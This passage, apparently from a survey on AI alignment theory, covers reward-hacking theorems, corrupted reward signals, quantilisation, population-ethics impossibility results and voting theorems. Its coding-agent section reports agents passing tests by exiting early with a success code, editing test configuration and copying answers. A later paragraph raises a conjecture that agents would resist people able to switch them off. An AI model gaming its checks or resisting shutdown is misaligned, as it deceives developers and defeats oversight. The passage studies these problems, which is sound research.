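5. So α equals β for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies the same way.

A longer proof covers robots whose action probabilities depend only on the present state. It applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with all sufficiently small variations of it. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, therefore doesn't help.

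Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, where every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. They construct the proxy by gradually changing the original function until two policies it ranked differently tie, before any pair has reversed order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on a single line. On a line, a reward function can only keep the original order, reverse it, or make every policy equal.

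This has limited use, because building the proxy this way requires knowing the true reward, and the proxy may differ from it by only a single tie. Neural networks may not fit either theorem well. A network with a limited number of adjustable weights can follow infinitely many policies, but these may be only a small part of all possible policies. For such infinite sets, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't.

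Skalse and colleagues also infer that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when compared with people's broader values. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if training would never come across it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot could neglect the dishes and solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that ruling out every such pair is too restrictive, and that a good definition needs a threshold, so that reward hacking occurs only when true reward falls below it. That would be closer to what developers worry about, although they would have to decide where to put the threshold. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

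### When the reward signal itself is wrong

A false reward signal can mislead an agent even when the reward function describes the goal perfectly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They distinguish the true reward of each state from the reward the agent observes there, both between 0 and 1.

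The bound in the earlier dessert example, half the largest regret, comes from their no-free-lunch theorem, which assumes that every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead and the corruption hides the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, so a policy that earns more in one world earns less in the other. The robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false.

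Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even when at most two states have corrupt rewards and many states are good. This is true even of an agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true reward. The agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so no other observation can contradict a reward that is too high.

The agent can avoid this problem if it can check a state's reward from elsewhere. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, and each has a reward of 0 or 1. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. Now suppose that in each state the agent can learn about both rewards, perhaps by asking a person, and the answer is "0 and 1" both times. That answer must be right, because otherwise both states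 would be corrupt.

If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or by taking the majority of observations from more than 2q different states. With two corrupt states, observations from five states are enough. The robot could observe the shower's reward from another state by asking someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

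Cross-checking works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. A faulty sensor in the bathroom fits that description, but a supervisor who holds the same mistaken opinion everywhere does not, and asking her five times just produces the mistake five times. (Biased human choices raise the separate problem of inferring the true reward.)

### Quantilisation

When cross-checking isn't possible, an agent can reduce the danger by optimising less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this called *quantilisation*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks randomly from the top 10%, for example, in proportion to their base probabilities.

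Picking from the top 10% of actions makes each of them ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution and rules out all the others. The expected harm that the utility function overlooks is therefore at most ten times what the base distribution would cause, provided the overlooked effects are never beneficial. If one in 10,000 of the actions a person might take causes a disaster, picking from the top 10% causes one at most once in 1,000 times, and picking from the top 1% at most once in 100. An agent that always takes the best-scoring action might cause a disaster every time.

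A larger pool of actions gives a stronger safety guarantee but a lower average score. The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilises repeatedly. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the agent picks from the top 10% each time, the disaster's probability can grow by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. Picking once among complete plans would keep the factor at ten, but the agent would have to rank those plans. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious source, but it is unavailable for tasks that no person has done.

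Everitt and colleagues study a version that picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If high-reward states are common and the agent can stay in the one it picks, its average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states and q the number of corrupt ones. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, this is about 0.06.

They also tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares. One square gave an observed reward of 1 but was really worth 0, between one and four goal squares were worth 0.9, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. They compared Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, with a quantiliser that used the theorem's recommended threshold of 0.8. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

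| Goal squares | Q-learning: observed reward | Q-learning: true reward | Quantiliser: true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantiliser did much better with several goals, but almost as badly with one goal, where high-reward squares are much rarer than the theorem assumes. Its results also varied widely from run to run, so the owner of a single robot could get a bad result even when the average is good.

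### Reward hacking in coding agents

Programming gives researchers a convenient way to measure reward hacking. The proxy is usually a set of automated tests.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed essentially all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

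Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but it also includes failures caused by lack of skill. A weak programmer who never thought of using two features together would produce the same gap as one who wrote code only to pass the tests. Smaller models have larger gaps, which lack of skill explains at least as well as reward hacking does.

Like the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the visible tests omit something people want, in this case that the features work together. But the theorems also assume that the omitted attribute competes with the measured ones for resources. An agent with enough time can make the features work together and still pass every visible test, so the theorems don't imply that the gap is unavoidable.

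Some hacks interfere with the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard programming-contest problems, each with at most ten tests. One hack ends the program early with the exit code that signals success, and another adds a configuration file that can change how the testing software reports its results. The researchers inspected 200 submissions labelled as each type of hack and confirmed that all 400 were hacks. The false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 1%, but this check doesn't measure how many hacks went unlabelled.

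These hacks closely match Everitt and colleagues' model, because the submission corrupts the only signal about its own quality. Rerunning the tests on a separate machine the submission can't alter would provide the safe state their theorem requires.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) began as a search for tasks that models solve on some attempts but not others, which are the most useful for training. Records of the attempts showed that on hard problems leading models tended to obtain the answer rather than work it out. Some models identified the task as a benchmark and exploited it anyway. The tests and the developer's goal are a hackable pair in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, because the tests rank a copied solution above an honest attempt that fails, while a developer who wants the model to learn programming would prefer the honest attempt. However, the researchers chose tasks at the edge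 of the models' ability, so cheating is probably less common in routine work.

### Keeping a proxy useful

The theorems do not rule out a proxy that people stop using, or change, before it does harm. In the example with two goods, an agent that started at 20/80, increased the first good and stopped at 50/50 would reach the best possible outcome.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turn this into a procedure. At regular intervals, people give the robot a new proxy containing the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At 20/80, an extra unit of the first good is worth about twice as much as one of the second, so the proxy should count the first good. At 50/50, an extra unit of either good is worth the same, so people should switch the robot off. Each step improves true value if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't destroy resources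 for no benefit. Without the second condition, the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be never to switch it on.

If the robot can also leave everything outside the proxy unchanged, people can do better still by having it trade off only the most and least valuable attributes at each step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually reaches the best possible state, given further assumptions about how value and costs change. They acknowledge that leaving a large and partly unknown set of attributes unchanged is itself a hard problem.

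*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) aims for a much narrower guarantee. It uses feedback to correct a proxy until the proxy is unhackable over just two policies, the one that maximises the corrected proxy and a trusted reference policy. If the first policy scores higher than the second on the corrected proxy, it is no worse under the true reward. The guarantee does not cover the policies that training passes through.

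Researchers agree less about whether weaker optimisation is worthwhile. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that it would reduce performance too much, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is accurate. But the loss depends on how many good options score nearly as well as the best one. In the boat race, circling earned only about 20% more points than winning, so Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantiliser could choose among many winning strategies by accepting a score lower by about that much.

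*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* favours limiting how far ahead agents are trained to plan. It cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who trained language-model agents using an overseer's approval of each step instead of rewards for later outcomes. This prevented hacks that take several steps. For example, an agent that first writes the tests and then the program would normally gain by writing tests that are easy to pass. Here it gets no credit for passing them later, so it has no reason to make them easy unless the overseer approves of easy tests. The overseer has to judge whether each step will turn out well, and her approval is itself a proxy for what people want.

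## Population ethics and the case against a single objective function

The theorems about proxies assume that the goal a proxy stands for ranks outcomes consistently. People's judgements may not provide such a ranking when a decision affects how many people will ever live.

Suppose a hospital system can spend its budget either on fertility treatment that leads to 100 more births or on hip replacements for 2,000 patients. An objective function gives each outcome a number, so it ranks these two even though they contain different people, and even if its designers never thought about the question. Philosophers use the term *population axiology* for a ranking of populations by how good they are. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that health services already rely on something similar. Britain's National Health Service values treatments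 by the years of life they add, weighted by quality, and an AI system that used this measure would inherit its problems.

### Total and average welfare

The simplest way to rank populations is by total welfare. Let 0 stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 for a life barely worth living, and 80 for an excellent one. Ten billion people at 80 have a total of 800 billion. Any population of more than 800 billion people at 1 has a higher total, so it counts as better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this result the *repugnant conclusion* in 1984.

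Enough lives barely worth living can also outweigh extreme suffering. A billion people in agony at −80, together with 881 billion at welfare 1, have a total welfare of 801 billion, so they too outrank the ten billion excellent lives. Arrhenius calls this the *very repugnant conclusion* in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011).

Ranking populations by their average welfare avoids both results, but it counts a good life as a loss whenever that life falls below the average. Start again with ten billion people at 80:

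| Change | New average |
| --- | --- |
| Add 1 billion people at 70 | 79.1 |
| Add 10 million people at −80 | 79.8 |

Adding ten million people in agony can leave average welfare higher than adding a billion people with very good lives would. Eckersley lists this as the *sadistic conclusion*. By this measure, a single person with a welfare of 81 is also better than ten billion people at 80. If everyone alive were at −80, creating more people at −79 would count as an improvement.

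### Four conditions that conflict

A cleverer formula might avoid all of these results, but the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that make this unlikely. The simplest uses four conditions, each of which assumes that other things are equal:

- *Quality*: some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
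- *Dominance addition*: making everyone in a population better off, while also adding people with positive welfare, does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion*: take any group at a high level of welfare, and any two lower levels. If enough people are at the lowest level, putting everyone in both groups at the middle level is at least as good.
- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.

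The quality condition rules out the repugnant conclusion. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas derives it from the other three conditions in three steps. To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose that World 1 below is the excellent population that must exist under the quality condition, and that 990 billion people at welfare 1 are enough for inequality aversion to apply.

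| World | Who lives in it | Compared with the world before | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 billion at 80 | | |
| 2 | 10 billion at 81 and 990 billion at 1 | At least as good | Dominance addition |
| 3 | 1,000 billion at 2 | At least as good | Inequality aversion |
| 4 | 1,000 billion at 3 | Better | Egalitarian dominance |

If each world is at least as good as the one before, and the last step is a strict improvement, then World 4 is better than World 1. But lives at welfare 3 are still barely worth living, so the quality condition requires World 1 to be at least as good as World 4. No ranking can satisfy both requirements. The same three steps work from any excellent population, so starting with a different one doesn't avoid the contradiction.

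### What philosophers give up

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) rejects the quality condition and accepts the repugnant conclusion. Huemer defends the step from World 1 to World 2 by asking what each person has reason to prefer. The original people are slightly happier in World 2, and the added people would rather have lives barely worth living than none.

He then explains why the conclusion might seem wrong even if it is true. People comparing the two worlds tend to imagine living in each and prefer to be at 80, but that preference doesn't account for how many others get to live. They also can't picture large numbers, so a billion feels much like a million. This second bias could distort how people judge the argument as well as its conclusion, since the step from World 2 to World 3 also requires weighing a loss to billions against a gain to hundreds of billions.

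Someone might accept the repugnant conclusion but reject the very repugnant conclusion, because suffering seems to matter more than small pleasures. Arrhenius therefore replaces the quality condition with a weaker one. Roughly, it requires that for any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones. He argues that even this weaker condition conflicts with four others that are also hard to reject. Thomas found a mistake in the proof and could repair it only by proving a slightly weaker result, which he considers not much less repugnant.

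Another option is to reject inequality aversion, by holding that no number of small gains at the bottom can justify taking excellent lives away. Thomas explains that this is difficult because the theorems assume a fine-grained sequence of welfare levels, where neighbouring levels differ by about as much as eating a gram of chocolate. Anyone who thinks that excellent lives are in a category of their own seems to have to say which gram separates them from other lives.

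Other philosophers deny that all populations can be ranked. Two populations are *unranked* if neither is at least as good as the other. Allowing unranked populations does not by itself avoid the theorems, because neither Arrhenius nor Thomas assumes that every pair is ranked. If Worlds 1 and 4 are unranked, World 1 is not at least as good as World 4, so the quality condition still fails, though less badly than if World 4 were better.

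### Eckersley's two alternatives

Eckersley builds his proposal on these milder failures. A strict objective function is a *total order*, which ranks every pair of outcomes, so it must flatly contradict at least one of the conditions. He argues that designers should not choose which condition to contradict, because there is no philosophical or political consensus about which is wrong. Learning the objective from people does not help if the result is still a total order. The people who provide the training data also have the same conflicting intuitions.

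Brcic and Yampolskiy describe this conflict as a limit on alignment among many agents. But unlike Arrow's theorem, which is about combining different people's rankings, it can arise within one person's judgements. Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions should have objectives that are explicitly uncertain, and suggests two ways to represent the uncertainty.

His first alternative is a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs unranked. He gives Broome's "vague neutral-level theory" as an example. A simple version subtracts a neutral level from each person's welfare before adding up the results, but leaves open where that level lies, say between 0 and 10. One world is better than another only if it has the higher sum for every neutral level in the range. In billions, the sums at the two ends of the range are:

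| World | Neutral level 0 | Neutral level 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | 700 |
| 2 | 1,800 | −8,200 |
| 3 | 2,000 | −8,000 |
| 4 | 3,000 | −7,000 |

World 4 is better than World 3, which is better than World 2, wherever the neutral level lies. World 1 comes first or last depending on that level, so it is unranked against the other three.

Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must be unranked. Suppose that only the comparison between Worlds 1 and 2 were unranked. World 1 would be at least as good as World 4, which is better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2. World 1 would then be better than World 2, which contradicts the assumption that they are unranked. The same reasoning applies to any other single comparison. Eckersley states the result as two uncertain conditions, which is correct when each comparison relies on a different condition.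 In longer proofs that use one condition repeatedly, both unranked comparisons might rely on the same condition.

The second alternative is a probability distribution over total orders. The system might be 70% sure that World 1 is better than World 4, and 30% sure of the opposite. Every total order gets at least one of the four required comparisons wrong, so the probabilities of getting each one wrong must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a circle of n comparisons, Eckersley's lower bound is

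1/n.

A system that is 95% sure of each of the first three comparisons must therefore be at least 85% sure that the fourth is wrong, meaning that World 4 is better than World 1.

The bound becomes very weak for long proofs, falling to 0.1% with 1,000 comparisons. Counting conditions instead of comparisons gives a more useful figure. If a theorem has five conditions, every total order violates at least one of them somewhere, so at least one condition has at least a 20% chance of being violated, however many comparisons the proof needs.

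### Acting on an uncertain objective

A system with a partial order still needs a rule for what to do when its options are unranked. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the unranked options as equally good, or do research to settle the question. He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is often one of the options in dispute, since a hospital that funds neither treatment also affects who will be born. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) quotes Broome on the same difficulty: "we have to act; climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out".

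Choosing freely among unranked options can also lead to a clearly bad result. Suppose a planning system uses the neutral-level theory above and considers three plans:

- Plan A: 10 billion people at 80
- Plan B: 10 billion people at 79 and 990 billion at 5
- Plan C: 10 billion people at 79

A and B are unranked, and so are B and C. The system may therefore switch from A to B, and later from B to C, although C is worse than A for everyone. Treating unranked plans as equally good would be inconsistent, because A would equal B and B would equal C, yet A is better than C. The system can avoid ending up with C by keeping a record of the plans it has given up and rejecting any plan worse than one of them.

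A distribution over orders gives the system more information, but some ways of using it bring back the original problem. For example, a system that is unsure whether total or average welfare matters could combine the two into one score, the total in billions plus ten times the average. Ten billion people at welfare 80 would then score 800 on each part, or 1,600 in all, but any population of more than 1,590 billion people at welfare 1 would score higher. The combined score is a new total order, and the repugnant conclusion returns, though it takes about twice as many people as it would under the total alone. Eckersley makes the same objection to combining theories with fixed weights.

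His own decision rules avoid this by using only the probability that one option is better than another. But a system that always switches to the option more likely to be better can end up back where it started. Suppose it considers four comparisons: World 2 is better than World 1, World 3 than World 2, World 4 than World 3, and World 1 than World 4. If it gives a 25% probability to each of four total orders, and each order rejects a different one of these comparisons, it is 75% sure of each comparison and will switch from World 1 through Worlds 2, 3 and 4 back to World 1.

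Another of Eckersley's rules chooses the option most likely to be best if it leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Here each world has a 25% chance of being the best, so the system asks. The supervisor has no better answer to the underlying question, but the decision stays with somebody who can be held responsible for it. Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise want systems to offer a person several options, none of which is worse than another on every criterion, and a way to undo the choice. The second feature is little help here, because nobody can undo bringing a person into existence.

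### How many systems face this choice?

Most AI systems never compare populations of different sizes. When the number of people is fixed, total and average welfare always rank outcomes the same way, and ranking by total welfare violates none of the four conditions. The conflict between those conditions is therefore no reason to give a coding assistant a partial order. Eckersley similarly concedes that self-driving cars will hardly ever face the deliberate choice between lives that people often debate.

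The proof also requires very large populations. If a system's options never involve more than 100 billion people, ranking by total welfare never puts lives at welfare 3 above ten billion lives at welfare 80, because 100 billion lives at welfare 3 total only 300 billion, while the ten billion lives total 800 billion. A total order can satisfy people's intuitions in the cases a system will encounter, even though no total order can satisfy them in all possible cases.

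Eckersley replies that the tension already arises in small decisions. He is right that the hospital's designers can't avoid it, since total and average welfare can disagree about a single birth. But they only need a defensible policy on fertility treatment, a much smaller task than ranking all possible populations. He also expects similar conflicts over freedom, knowledge and fairness, which would affect many more systems. For most of these goals this is his conjecture, since researchers have studied them far less than welfare.

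He has another reason for wanting powerful systems to have uncertain objectives. He conjectures that an agent certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, while an agent with uncertain objectives will do so only if the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the exception in the second may be very large, because people who can switch an agent off threaten nearly every objective it might have. An agent unsure which objective is right could therefore still have a reason to stop them.

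## Voting theorems and the aggregation of conflicting preferences

An AI system that serves many people has to deal with conflicts between people as well as conflicts within each person's judgements. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an AI assistant and must choose one policy for questions about medicines. The assistant can answer directly, ask why the person wants to know, or refer them to a pharmacist.

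| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Answer | Ask | Refer |
| Ben | Ask | Refer | Answer |
| Chloe | Refer | Answer | Ask |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. Chloe, for example, dislikes personal questions even more than risky answers. But Ana and Chloe prefer Answer to Ask, Ana and Ben prefer Ask to Refer, and Ben and Chloe prefer Refer to Answer. This pattern is a *Condorcet cycle*, after the French mathematician who studied it in the eighteenth century. Whichever policy the three adopt, two of them would rather switch to another. If they vote on two policies first and then compare the winner with the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

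### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other method could do better than majority voting. He studied social welfare functions that take a ranking from each person and produce a ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the function works for every combination of rankings.
- *Ordering*: the result is a complete and consistent ranking, so if the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z.
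- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the group ranks X against Y depends only on how each person ranks X against Y.
- *No dictator*: there is no one whose preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow's theorem states that with at least three options and a finite number of people, no social welfare function meets all five.

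The proof uses *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members prefer one option to another, the final ranking puts that option higher, whatever anyone else thinks. By unanimity, the group of all voters is decisive. The main step shows that every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose Ana and Ben together are decisive, and everyone has the preferences in the table.

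1. Ana and Ben both prefer Ask to Refer, so the final ranking puts Ask above Refer.
2. If it also puts Answer above Refer, Ana has won that comparison alone, because Ben and Chloe prefer Refer.
3. If it doesn't, Refer is at least level with Answer. Ask is then above Answer, and Ben has won that comparison alone, because Ana and Chloe prefer Answer.
4. By independence, whoever won will win the same comparison every time the other two disagree, wherever anyone ranks the remaining option.

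Someone who can win one comparison against everyone else can win them all. Suppose Ana wins Answer against Refer even when Ben and Chloe disagree. Suppose also that she ranks Answer first, Refer second and Ask last, while Ben and Chloe both rank Refer first. The final ranking puts Answer above Refer because Ana wins that comparison, and Refer above Ask because everyone agrees. It therefore puts Answer above Ask, although Ben and Chloe may rank those two either way. By independence, Ana wins that comparison whatever they think. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes Ana a dictator.

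For a larger population, the proof splits a decisive group in two and gives everyone outside the group Chloe's ranking. Repeated splitting eventually leaves a decisive group of one person.

### Giving up one condition

Each condition is necessary, because some rule meets the other four.

| Condition given up | A rule that meets the others | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting by an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences | Doesn't cover people like Chloe |
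| Ordering | Majority voting on each pair | Cycles |
| Unanimity | The same fixed ranking every time | Ignores everyone |
| Independence | The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking | A third option can reverse the order of two others |
| No dictator | Ana's ranking | Ignores everyone except Ana |

Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite. The policies, from least to most cautious, are Answer, Ask and Refer. Chloe breaks this pattern by ranking Ask last. If she ranked it second, Ask would beat each of the other policies by two votes to one, and the cycle would disappear. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, classify single-peakedness as a property of people's preferences, not of the voting rule, so designers can check for it but can't create it by choosing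 a different rule.

The ordering condition can also be partly relaxed. For example, the group could rank one option above another only if everyone prefers it, and otherwise treat the two as tied. This avoids cycles but gives every person a veto. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes from decades of research that a method based on rankings has to weaken independence to avoid dictators, ruling minorities and vetoes.

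Many methods do this, and they can disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The ranked pairs method ignores A's win over B, the narrowest majority in the cycle, and elects B.

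The Borda result also depends on where voters rank A. If every voter moved A to last place without changing the order of B and C, B would win with 36 points to C's 33.

### Voters who misreport

Arrow's theorem takes people's rankings as given, but people may lie about them. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any rule except a dictatorship, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The theorem applies to rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win.

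For example, suppose nine people use instant runoff to choose the assistant's policy:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Answer | Ask | Refer |
| 3 | Refer | Ask | Answer |
| 2 | Ask | Answer | Refer |

If everyone votes honestly, Ask is eliminated first and Answer beats Refer by six votes to three. This is the worst result for the three people who favour Refer. If one of them misreports her preferences by putting Ask first, Refer is eliminated instead and Ask beats Answer by five votes to four, a result she prefers.

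People who rate an AI's answers can do the same. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, an evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the system uses the average, an honest rating produces a score of 5, but a rating of 0 lowers the score to 4, closer to her 3. If the system uses the median, the score is 6 either way. When each evaluator only wants the score to be as close as possible to her own opinion, no one can gain by misreporting if the system uses the median. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because such preferences are single-peaked.

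Rules that use chance can also be completely safe from manipulation, but Gibbard proved in 1977 that the only such rules that always pick an option everyone ranks first, when there is one, are *random dictatorships*. A random dictatorship draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that person's first choice. If all nine voters are equally likely to be drawn, Answer wins with probability 4/9, Refer with 3/9 and Ask with only 2/9, although majorities prefer Ask to each of the other options. A random dictatorship also never chooses an option that everyone ranks second.

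### Private choices and shared principles

Amartya Sen's liberal paradox (1970) is about choices that people think should be left to the individual. Suppose an assistant has one copy of an explicit novel and can send it to Priya, to Leo or to nobody. Priya would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it herself than let Leo enjoy it. Leo would most like Priya to read it, because he thinks she needs it most, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

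| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Priya | Nobody | Priya | Leo |
| Leo | Priya | Leo | Nobody |

Sen proved that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, respect unanimity, and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. Suppose an assistant can send a document to Priya, to Leo, or to nobody. If Priya decides what she reads, the assistant can't send it to her, because she prefers that nobody have it. If Leo decides what he reads, the assistant can't withhold it from everyone, because he would rather have it himself. The only option left is sending it to Leo, but both of them prefer sending it to Priya. Sen's theorem doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives or require a full group ranking.

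The paradox depends on Priya and Leo caring about what the other reads. If each cared only about their own reading, both could have the final say without conflict.

Groups can also contradict themselves when they vote on principles. Suppose an assistant should refuse a request if it is dangerous and the user has no good reason for making it, and three judges review a case:

| Judge | Is it dangerous? | Is there no good reason? | Should the assistant refuse? |
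| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For linked questions like these, no rule can accept every consistent set of opinions, treat all judges alike and all questions alike, and always give complete and consistent answers.

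The judges can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. A company uses the first method when it asks the public to vote on principles for its AI, and the second when it asks people to vote on the AI's answers. The AI may behave differently depending on the method, even if the same public votes.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the principles could be the voters, each ranking the AI's possible answers. Arrow's theorem then applies to the principles, but a dictator is less objectionable among principles than among people, who have a claim to equal treatment. Nayebi's ranked safety objectives, for example, make the first objective a dictator, because its ranking always overrides the others.

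How a system combines principles still matters. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) imagine a moderation system deciding whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a photograph from the Vietnam War that shows a naked child. The photograph's historical importance and public domain status favour keeping it, while the child's nudity counts against keeping it. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, the system must keep the photograph. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither option is permissible, because keeping the photograph shows a child's nudity and removing it suppresses a historical record.

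### Adding information about intensity

The theorems make different assumptions about the information available. In Arrow's theorem, the voting rule receives everyone's complete ranking but no information about how strongly people feel. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem drops the assumption that people report their rankings honestly. Sen's theorem adds information about which choices are each person's own business. The judges give only yes or no answers, without degrees of confidence.

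Knowing how strongly people feel can resolve a Condorcet cycle. Suppose the first three users give these scores, which agree with their rankings:

| Person | Answer | Ask | Refer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Chloe | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 11 |

Ask has the highest total. But if we multiply Chloe's scores by ten, the totals become 30, 18 and 38, and Refer wins, even though her scores still describe the same preferences in the same proportions. The totals are meaningful only if one point represents the same benefit to each person, and rankings don't contain that information. Arrow's result therefore still applies to scores without a common scale.

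John Harsanyi's theorem, from 1955, shows what follows from utilities. Suppose that each person has preferences between gambles and follows the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the group does too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility W must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

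W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ.

The theorem does not supply the weights a₁ to aₙ, so somebody still has to decide how much one of Chloe's points counts relative to one of Ana's.

Harsanyi's assumptions also exclude some concerns about equality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer that gives every user a utility of 2 with one that gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the product of the utilities is higher for the first answer (4 rather than 3 with two users).

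Suppose a coin toss decides which user gets 3 and which gets 1. Each user expects 2, the same as from the first answer, so both are indifferent between the two options. A group that maximises the product would still prefer the first answer, because its product is 4, while the coin toss gives 3 however it lands. This violates Harsanyi's condition that the group must be indifferent whenever all its members are. Anyone who wants an AI to favour broad approval over benefits for one side must therefore reject one of his assumptions. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about probabilities, which is unlikely when people disagree about what an AI's actions will cause.

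If people's utilities are known, maximising total welfare may be computationally easy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that when preferences are linear, this is a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Measuring the utilities is harder, since comparisons between pairs of answers usually don't reveal how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

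*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) combines the preferences of people with different reward functions without needing a common scale to compare their rewards. It uses the sizes of sets of possible behaviours as information about each person's rankings. For example, a policy can be rated by the share of all possible behaviours it beats under one person's reward function. Multiplying that person's rewards by ten doesn't change the share. This makes voting methods usable for whole policies, but it doesn't show whether one person cares more than another.

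### From voting rules to AI

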